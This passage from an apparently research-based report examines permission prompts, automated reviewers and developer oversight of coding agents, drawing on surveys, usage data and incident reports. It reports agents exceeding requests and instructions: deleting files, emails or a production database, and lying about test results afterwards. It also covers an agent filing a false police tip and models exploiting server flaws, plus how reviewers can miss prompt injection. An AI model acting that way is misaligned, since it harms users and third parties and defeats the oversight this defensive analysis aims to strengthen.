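None of these figures measure damage. Anthropic came closer by comparing sessions with manual approval to sessions with automated review. It started with sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

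Serious harm (level 7 or above) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. This is some evidence from real work in favor of automated review, but several kinds of selection could produce a gap this large or hide a larger one.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 with automated review. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automated ones, so automated review would have the lower percentage but more harm. This could happen if, for example, a blocked attempt were enough to flag a session. Anthropic doesn't give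 the number of flagged or total sessions, so readers can't rule this out.

Users also chose their mode, because automated review was not yet the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses automated review for most work but checks every tool call by hand when the agent touches production systems. If others do the same, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and could have a higher rate of harm even if manual review is safer.

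Session length may have had the opposite effect. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with automated review than under the previous default. A longer session gives the agent more chances to do damage, so automated review might look better per action than per session.

Allow rules also complicate the comparison. Under automated review, Claude Code sets aside broad rules for Python or the whole shell so that the reviewer sees the commands. Those rules still apply in manual sessions, so some of the harm there may have come from actions that no person saw. If so, the gap is partly due to broad allow rules, and users may answer prompts better than the 6.3% implies.

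Anthropic says automated review became the default for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026 but remained optional for large organisations. A fairer test would compare the change in harm per session in the two groups before and after that date. This would remove much of the effect of users choosing a mode for each task, but it would need a sample of all sessions, not just flagged ones.

Outside researchers have few ways to run such a test. Anthropic notes that AI companies often publish analyses that address their own questions rather than those of outside researchers, and it has let three outside institutions study Claude usage in a pilot. *SWE-chat* (2026) is an independent, public collection of coding-agent sessions, which contained 2 million tool calls from more than 700 repositories by September 2026. The developers who contributed chose to share their sessions and work on public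 code, so they aren't typical either, but others can check what the agents did.

### Reviewing the agent's code

Many teams also check an agent's work through pull requests, which are proposed code changes that another developer can approve, comment on or send back before they take effect. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. The reviews covered about seven months of 2025.

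When the reviews are sorted by the reviewer's experience and divided into ten groups, the approval rate rises from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced. The average number of comments on specific lines of code falls by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval rose less when each person's earlier reviews are compared with their later ones, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This is probably the better estimate of how individuals changed, since the most experienced group may contain more reviews from the busiest people. About half of the reviewers came to approve more often, and 28% less often.

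Habituation could explain this pattern, but so could justified trust. The agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers should have approved more of it. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they looked for indirect evidence.

Approval of agents' pull requests rose while approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Smaller changes might have been easier to approve, but the agents' later changes weren't smaller. For individual reviewers, experience predicted approval better than the date did. If better models fully explained the rise, the date should have mattered more, although experience and date are hard to separate because both increase together. Experience can also justify trust, because a team may learn which tasks to give an agent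 and how to describe them, which would improve the agent's pull requests even if the model stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. They argue that a reviewer whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely. But comments don't measure inspection very well, because a reviewer who reads every line of a correct change may have nothing to say about it. Better code would therefore produce more approvals and fewer comments, just as habituation would.

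Waiting times don't settle the question either. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The researchers think the requests spent longer in a queue, since the figure includes the time before anyone looked at them. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by planting known faults in agents' pull requests and checking whether experienced reviewers miss more of them.

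Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) tracked 230 agent pull requests that developers had merged into public projects in May and early June 2026, and 44.3% had no human reviewer other than the author. Some of those authors may have read the code carefully before merging it, but GitHub would show that only if someone posted a review.

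## What developers say about approving and disabling

Usage records show which answer a developer clicked, but not whether they read the prompt or why they turned prompts off. Researchers asked developers directly in two studies published in October and November 2026. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Neither study measured harm, so they can show where people pay little attention but not whether this causes harm.

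### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Being more careful with secrets makes sense, but internet access is also risky because a web page can carry a prompt injection and stolen keys leave the machine over a network connection.

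Developers who review code carefully don't always review actions carefully. About half the sample said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

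Code review also can't make up for careless approval, because an agent can read a password file or delete a database table without leaving any sign of it in the finished code. A log of the agent's actions would show what happened, but only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited those actions.

The 64% figure comes from a heavily screened sample. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed 251 for finishing too quickly, all from people recruited through social media and referrals. Bots and AI agents now fill in paid surveys, so strict screening probably improved the data. But it may also have removed real developers who were in a hurry, who may also be quicker to click through permission prompts.

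The wording of the question could have the opposite effect, because it didn't ask about allow rules and some respondents may have counted actions they had approved in advance. Approving a familiar test command at a glance can also be reasonable. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake.

### Awareness and autonomy

In this survey, 147 developers had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 70% of them said they often approved some type of action without close review. Among the 46 who had heard of none, 43% said the same. Security advice often assumes instead that people will take more care once they know what can go wrong.

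Developers who knew of incidents had 2.76 times the odds of approving without close review (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78), after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and for how they were recruited. Heavy use could have explained the gap, since people who work with agents all day hear about more incidents and answer more prompts. Starting from 43%, however, that odds ratio gives about 68%, so the adjustment removed very little of the gap.

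However, the adjustment only partly accounts for heavy use. Half the sample used agents daily, but the survey didn't measure how many prompts each person answered, and one daily user may answer ten while another answers hundreds.

Risk tolerance could also matter. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 Microsoft developers and found that those with more AI experience and more tolerance for risk accepted more AI autonomy. Such people might try more agents, run into more trouble and read fewer prompts. Some of Wu's respondents may also have approved carelessly first and then learned about incidents by causing one.

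The result therefore doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, but it doesn't support the idea that awareness is enough either. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour. Its researchers interviewed 15 software engineers and watched them complete security-related tasks with AI assistants. None of the engineers included security requirements in their first instructions, not even those who had just described the relevant weakness in the interview.

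High stakes didn't reliably make people more careful either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other respondents did for six of the seven action types. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers were less willing to let AI act on tasks they felt accountable for. The results may differ because Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers what they would accept, while Wu and colleagues asked what they did.

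Wu and colleagues found no reliable association between how much autonomy developers gave their agents and whether they used other safeguards, such as restricting access or requiring a second reviewer. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with the use of 10 safeguards, and none of the 110 combinations showed a reliable association. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy may still have used safeguards, since 53% of the whole sample restricted what their agents could access. But they also tended to review permission prompts less closely. A security boundary would help them most, because their prompts provide the least protection.

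### Watching the agent instead

Some developers may read prompts less closely because they watch the agent as it works. In Wu's survey, 57% said they watched its output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This fits Anthropic's usage data on interruptions.

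Interviews suggest that much of this watching is brief. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. The developers rarely followed an agent in real time and mainly reviewed its work afterwards. When they did look at its logs or reasoning, they usually skimmed them. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The interviews are a year older than Wu's survey, and developers may watch more closely now that agents take on longer tasks.

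### Something concrete to check

One habit in Wu's survey did go with more careful approval. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has added or removed, were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review:

- reading secrets or other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or confidential data
- changing deployment, database or production settings
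- running destructive or privileged commands

The associations were modest. If a developer who inspected diffs were paired at random with one who didn't, the first would be the more careful of the two about 25 to 33 percentage points more often than the second. Wu and colleagues also tested 76 combinations of review habit and action type, and only six showed a reliable association. In one of the six, the habit was linked to less caution, as developers who consulted documentation were more likely to approve reading secrets without close review.

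Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff helps by giving people something concrete to check. But a code diff doesn't show which secrets a command will read, so it can't directly explain why people who inspect diffs approve such a command more carefully. They may simply be more used to asking what an agent is about to change.

The prompt experiment by Hossain and colleagues is better evidence because it varied what reviewers saw. The fullest prompt cut unsafe approvals by more than half and raised the share of correct answers about the requested action from 57.1% to 81.7%. It also raised participants' workload ratings from 27.3 to 43.0.

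A harness could apply the same idea by listing the files a command would delete or the people who would receive a document. This works only when the harness can predict the effects, which it can't do reliably for `cargo build`.

### Which requests people refuse

Of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 107 answered questions about permission requests. The table shows what they said about different requests and circumstances.

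| Request or circumstance | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to allow | 98.1% |
| Agent runs in an isolated environment | More likely to allow | 82.2% |
| Access has clear limits | More likely to allow | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to allow | 69.2% |
| Request doesn't fit the task | Less likely to allow | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never allow | 61.7% |
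| Access to email or other personal information | Would never allow | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never allow | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Would never allow | 23.4% |

Developers don't need a prompt for requests they would never allow. If they are sure an agent should not have administrator rights, they can withhold them before work starts, when there is no deadline or half-finished task. Deletion is harder to decide in advance because most people would allow it in some circumstances. But few developers seem to put even their firm refusals into settings, since deny rules were rare in the files UpGuard collected.

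Yan's experiment also showed that what people say they would refuse doesn't reliably predict what they do. Salerno's respondents chose from a list of answers based on the interviews, and the list may have suggested limits they had never thought about. They were unpaid volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, and just over half worked in Sweden or Brazil. People with strong views on permissions may have been more likely to take part.

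Checking whether a request fits the task helps catch overreach that looks out of place, but a prompt injection can make an agent request something that seems to belong. An agent can also overreach using access it already has. One interviewee gave an agent access to the whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too.

### Time pressure, trust and repetition

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. In another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so the answers depend heavily on the wording. But people in Anthropic's experiment blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Careful readers can still miss a danger, but people may also overestimate how carefully they read.

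Interviewees cited time pressure and frequent prompts as reasons for paying less attention. One said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

Trust had a similar effect. In the survey, 57.0% of respondents were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely after it had worked reliably. A good record is evidence that an agent makes few mistakes on its own. It is weaker evidence that the agent will resist prompt injection, because an agent that has handled a hundred harmless web pages may still follow hidden instructions on the next one.

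A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. If a busy developer approves 20 uploads without reading the prompts, a system that learned from those clicks might allow every later upload automatically, which the developer never meant to permit. An allow rule saved in a hurry has the same effect, though the user at least chose to save it.

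A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected the limit they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. That would make the user's wishes clearer, but unlike a sandbox, it would still rely on the agent to judge correctly whether another method counts as the same approach.

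### Whether the action can be undone

People also considered whether they could undo an action. One interviewee questioned requests to delete files and preferred to delete them themselves, but also relied on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of a project's files. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether and how an action can be reversed, with stronger warnings for actions that can't be.

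This would direct attention to the prompts most worth reading carefully. But the harness would need a way to check whether a usable backup exists, and restoring files can't undo some harms, such as a published password.

### Why people switch prompts off

The reason developers give most readily for using bypass mode is that it demands less of their attention. The software developer Willison said in a talk that Claude Code's default mode needed constant attention, whereas bypass mode let him leave the agent to solve hard problems while he did something else. He said bypass mode felt like a completely different product, but in the same talk he told the audience never to use it. The users whose reports Zhong and colleagues studied accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

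Others turn off prompts when they think little is at stake. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype needed only for a demonstration. That is reasonable on a separate machine, but on the developer's usual laptop the agent can reach far more than the prototype.

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes Willison as saying he runs agents without approvals on tasks where he is confident that malicious instructions can't get in. This protects against prompt injection if he judges the task correctly, but an agent that sees only trusted text can still make mistakes or overreach. Willison also recommends a sandbox, which would contain some of the resulting damage.

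In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they blocked them from making unapproved system changes. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, but that figure counts sessions rather than people, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with these answers. Someone who approves every request without reading it can also truthfully say that their agent makes no unapproved changes.

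Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned more reliable work, 35% a clearer view of what the agent does and why, 34% limits such as permissions and protection of sensitive data, and 19% ways to contain or undo mistakes. One respondent wanted to decide exactly what an agent could access, change, delete or deploy, and not have to supervise every action.

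## Incident reports: which controls were present when agents did harm

Surveys and usage logs rarely record the damage agents do, but people who lose files to an agent often describe the loss publicly and mention the settings they were using. Their reports give some idea of which controls were in place and why those controls didn't prevent the harm.

### 290 reports about files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). These counts don't show which harness is safest, because a popular harness whose users complain in public will have more reports.

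The collection leaves out duplicates and cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. Its 290 reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated attacks) and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated effect). Zhong and colleagues developed their labels by hand on 100 reports, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its results.

Agents overwrote files in 44% of the 207 incidents and exploits, deleted files in 39%, and leaked secrets such as passwords and keys in the other 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases.

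In cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, apologised in 21%, and made false statements, such as inventing test results, in 11%. An agent that doesn't recognise damage it has caused will probably also fail to ask permission when it should, so it is safer to let the harness or the operating system decide when permission is needed.

Most users noticed the harm immediately (83%), while 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Security researchers reported the cases users never noticed, which typically involved credential theft. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because users can't report harm they don't know about.

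### Whether people got their files back

Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable. The user lost everything affected in 23% of cases and part of it, such as work not yet saved to Git, in 17%. The damage was easy to repair in 31% and took substantial effort to repair in 29%.

A backup helps only if the agent can't reach it. After Codex deleted a 2,200-line file, the user restored it from offline backups. In another case, Claude Code ran a deletion command in the wrong folder while the sandbox was turned off by the user. The command destroyed the project's Git history, including at least 76 commits that the user had not uploaded anywhere. Leaving the sandbox on might not have saved them, because Git keeps its history inside the project folder, where many sandboxes let an agent change anything.

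### Causes

Zhong and colleagues attribute each report to the model, the harness, the user's review of actions, or some combination of these. The counts overlap because many reports have several causes.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| **Harness** | **218** |
| A rule, filter or sandbox gave too little protection or did not fit the work | 147 |
| A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
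| **Model** | **168** |
| It took the wrong action | 130 |
| It did not follow an instruction | 56 |
| It followed a prompt injection | 21 |
| **User review** | **105** |
| Actions ran with automatic approval | 80 |
| The prompt did not show what the command would do | 31 |

These figures cover all 290 reports, including the 83 reports of weaknesses. Some reports are complaints about too many prompts, such as one from a Codex user on Windows who had to approve every shell command. So 218 is not the number of harms that a harness failed to stop.

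When the model took the wrong action, it often pursued the wrong goal (76 reports) or did more than the user had asked (50). In another 27 reports, it used a tool incorrectly. Prompt injection appears in only 21 reports, and several of those are demonstrations by security researchers, so most of the model's wrong actions in the collection were mistakes or overreach rather than the result of an attack.

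Some mistakes would have looked sensible in a permission prompt, so a user could easily have approved them. In one report, Anthropic's Cowork agent copied a set of legal documents and then deleted the originals. The copies were empty placeholders for files stored in iCloud, and the user lost 110 documents.

Instructions gave little protection. In 38 reports the model violated an instruction that was still in its context, and in 28 the harness had removed the instruction when it shortened a long conversation. In one case, Claude Code ran a Git command that the user's CLAUDE.md file prohibited and permanently deleted three days of work.

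The model was not a cause in 122 of the reports, so a better model would not have prevented those incidents. For example, one version of Cline, another coding agent, deleted recently edited files when the user cancelled a task. The bug was in the harness, so a permission prompt or automated reviewer that checks the model's tool calls would not have caught it.

### Rules, filters and sandboxes

In 106 of the 147 reports about inadequate protection, the problem involved only rules and filters, which are not security boundaries. The large number of harness failures therefore doesn't show that enforced limits don't work.

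The other 41 reports involved a sandbox that didn't fit the work. Some were too strict and blocked test suites, project builds or access to a graphics processor, which pushed users to turn them off. Others were too loose, and the agent could still delete or leak files inside them.

Some of the sandbox problems in the collection were ordinary malfunctions. For example, one Codex sandbox crashed on Linux systems that lacked a feature it needed, so users had to turn the sandbox off to work at all. A vendor can fix a fault like this without giving the agent any more access.

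A fixed policy can also lead users to remove protection for longer than they need to. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Permission that covered only the duplicates, or expired when the job was done, would have left the rest protected.

### What users approved

Some of the 80 reports with automatic approval came from users who had turned on bypass mode. User review contributed to 105 reports in total, so six must have involved both automatic approval and an uninformative prompt.

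One user approved the deletion of important configuration files several times without reading the prompts. Reading them would probably have helped, because the commands were plain deletions. Reading helps less when a prompt asks to run a setup script, as with `cargo build`.

In experiments with people approving agent actions, the block rates were 13.6% and 89%. If each of the 80 reports with automatic approval involved one dangerous action, users shown a prompt would have stopped between 11 and 71 of those actions at these rates. Even at the higher rate, nine would have gone ahead. This is only a rough illustration, since some of the 80 reports may describe no actual harm.

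### A production database

The 290 reports are about files, but agents also do damage through databases, email and websites. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, an online platform for building software, deleted a production database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion to an overly broad configuration that let the agent write to production resources during a development task.

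Wang and colleagues cite the case when discussing permissions that widen with every "always allow" and never narrow. Access that was too broad from the start would have had the same result. Either way, the agent had permission to change live data that a development task should not have needed to change.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, used an open-source agent called OpenClaw to manage email. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. She then connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so.

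The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue wrote in a post on 23 February 2026, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. TechBriefly reports that it deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that it tried to delete emails, so there is some doubt about how many she lost.

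Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to compaction, in which an agent shortens a long conversation to make room for more. The large inbox triggered compaction, which removed Yue's instruction. The same failure occurred in the 28 reports of dropped instructions. The weeks of good behaviour were misleading because a small test inbox may never have filled the agent's memory.

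Yue thought she had set up a confirmation step, but it existed only as a sentence in the conversation. Yan cites the case as evidence that such an instruction is not necessarily an enforced limit.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

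Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip through a web form about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms in general.

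The tip was marked as spam, and the police did not pass it on for investigation. They criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Anthropic believes clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of these failures, according to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). But it says vague tasks come up every day in real use. A list of prohibited actions will always leave something out, as the instructions about forms did. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

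### A test that was connected to the internet

The October cases were milder than four incidents Anthropic had disclosed earlier in the year, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models.

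The test relied on a security boundary that wasn't there. Someone could have found the error by trying to reach an outside address before the test began. A sandbox on a developer's laptop needs the same check, because a user who believes it is on may approve commands they would otherwise question.

### What another control might have changed

The answers in the table are inferences from the published accounts. Nobody has rerun these events with different controls.

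| Case | Permission prompt | Automated reviewer | Scoped credential | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production database | Might have helped if it named the live database | Might have helped if it knew the data was live | Would very likely have prevented the deletion | Would have limited the loss |
| Yue's inbox | Would probably have stopped the first deletion | Would probably have stopped it if it still had Yue's instruction | Read-only access would have prevented it | Would have restored the emails |
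| False police tip | Might have helped if someone had been there to answer | Would probably have blocked an invented witness statement | No effect, because anyone could use the form | No effect |
| Cybersecurity tests | Unlikely to help, because the task was to attack | Unlikely to help if it also believed the target was simulated | Little effect, because the error was in the network | Could not undo the access |

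Yue's case is the best argument for a permission prompt. She had just asked the agent to wait, so a request to delete something would have surprised her. But if she had already approved a clean-up and the harness had then asked about each of 200 emails, she might have stopped reading the prompts before a mistake appeared. Read-only access would have been enough at that point, since she had only asked the agent for suggestions. After checking its suggestions, she could have deleted the emails herself or given the agent wider access.

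The police tip shows why credentials can't be the only limit on what an agent can do. A control that let the agent read pages but blocked it from submitting forms would have stopped the tip without anyone having to judge whether it was true. It would also have blocked harmless submissions, which the test may have been partly meant to study.

In the cybersecurity tests, a permission prompt would have asked people to approve an attack they had set up on purpose. They could have read the prompt carefully and still approved the attack, because they were wrong about where the target was. An automated reviewer with the same false information would have had the same problem.

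### Why the reports can't give a failure rate

People write incident reports when something goes wrong, so harm that a control prevented usually goes unreported. Suppose permission prompts show users 100 dangerous commands. If users block 13.6%, about 86 commands run, and if they block 89%, 11 run. In both cases, every resulting report of harm describes a command that a user approved, so a reader can't tell from the reports whether users blocked few of the dangerous commands or most of them.

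In one exception, a user asked Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, to move a file, and it suggested deleting the whole folder. A permission prompt appears to have prevented the deletion. There may be thousands of similar cases that went unreported, because few people file a bug report after denying a request.

Reports about sandboxes have the same problem. Developers complain when a sandbox keeps them from running tests, but they may never know when it silently stops a program from reading a key. The 41 sandbox reports are therefore better evidence of the trouble sandboxes cause than of the harm they prevent.

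The reports also don't give the number of sessions or actions in which harm could have occurred, so they can't show how often it does. Automatic approval contributed to the incident in 28% of the 290 reports, which is close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This similarity doesn't show that bypass mode adds no risk, because the reports cover other harnesses and earlier dates, automatic approval includes more than bypass mode, and people who turn prompts off may do so mainly for safer work.

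Dramatic losses also attract more attention. Fortune (2026) described Yue as the most talked about person at Meta for a day, largely because someone who works on AI safety had lost control of an agent. If the same deletion had happened to someone unknown, it might have led only to a support request.

Anthropic's search for further cybersecurity incidents is one of the few cases where the number of transcripts searched is known, but the incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The initial scan covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It missed some transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the rate for the four incidents is about one in 120 million.

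Most of those 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they offered little opportunity for this kind of harm. Among the 9.2 million that the first stage of the search flagged, the rate was one in 2.3 million. The 9.2 million still include transcripts that merely mentioned a web address, and the rate leaves out milder cases such as the false police tip.

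## Automated reviewers: replacing the user's click with a model's judgement

An automated reviewer can check an agent's actions when nobody is there to answer prompts or the user has stopped reading them. The two reviewers with the most published detail are auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. Both let most actions run without interrupting the user, but they receive different information and cover different actions.

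### How auto mode decides

When the agent proposes an action in auto mode, Claude Code runs checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that produces a decision. Anthropic's documentation describes three main steps.

1. The user's own rules come first: deny rules, ask rules (which bring up a permission prompt) and narrow allow rules, such as one for `npm test`.
2. Claude Code then allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. Protected paths are an exception, and so is the first read outside the project.
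3. The reviewer, a separate model, judges almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.

Auto mode ignores broad allow rules, such as one that permits every Python command, so that the riskiest commands still reach the reviewer. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the review had two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no and had instructions to err towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the second stage reasoned through the same information before deciding. Most actions passed the first stage, so the slower check ran only occasionally.

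The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the CLAUDE.md file. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a bad action is safe. Claude Code also withholds the results of tool calls, because a web page or file could contain a prompt injection aimed at the reviewer. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

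If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, a reviewer that doesn't see the agent's text or the tool results can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. But when Anthropic tried including them, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

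### Consent, refusals and repeated blocks

By default, the reviewer blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and permanent destruction of files that existed before the session. It also blocks force pushes, which overwrite the history of a shared repository. The user can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and each approval normally covers one action. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough without the name of the branch.

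A user can also forbid an action by saying, for example, "don't push", and the reviewer should block pushes until the user changes their mind. But the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so it won't see the instruction if compaction has removed it, as happened to one of Summer Yue's instructions. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

The reviewer should never approve certain actions, even on request. The main one is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves, and organisations can add other prohibitions. These "hard denies" are stricter than the other rules, but a model still has to recognise that an action falls under them.

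When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block.

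After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. This gives a person a chance to step in when an agent keeps attempting blocked actions. In unattended runs, there is usually nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit, but by November it only refused the blocked action and let the agent continue.

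### From research preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the feature in March 2026 as a research preview for Team subscribers. Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August. In September, large organisations, developers paying through the API and customers of cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock still started in manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

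Version 2.1.283 then extended the default to every plan and provider. The table shows how sessions started in late November 2026.

| Type of session | Starting mode |
|---|---|
| Interactive session in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on any plan or provider | Auto mode |
| The same, in an organisation using the configuration for US health-privacy law | Manual |
| Unattended run with no mode specified | Manual, so Claude Code denies anything that needs approval and doesn't have it |
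| Session where the user or an administrator has chosen another mode | The chosen mode |
| Session where an administrator has turned auto mode off, or the model is too old for it | Manual, if auto mode would otherwise have applied |

Anthropic also announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans. Many people who use those apps don't write software and would find a raw shell command harder to judge than a developer would.

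### Auto-review in Codex

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which has a second Codex agent answer the requests that would otherwise have gone to a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the first agent works in the same sandbox as before, and actions within the sandbox's limits aren't reviewed. The second agent decides whether the first can reach a blocked network address, edit a file outside the permitted folders or run a command without the sandbox's restrictions.

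This reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's does. Its summary of the session includes the agent's visible messages and the results of relevant tool calls, and it can occasionally look things up. The extra information makes it easier to check whether job abc123 is the right one, but also exposes the reviewer to the agent's arguments and to any instructions hidden in the tool results. Anthropic chose to keep both out of Claude Code's reviewer.

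After a refusal, the agent must find a safer approach or ask the user, and may not seek the same result by another route. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more attempt, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse it.

In the illustrative breakdown by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer refused seven actions. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user would have faced 3 interruptions instead of 720. A mistake by the reviewer could affect only the 7.2% of actions that needed to go beyond the sandbox.

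### Who tested the reviewers, and on what

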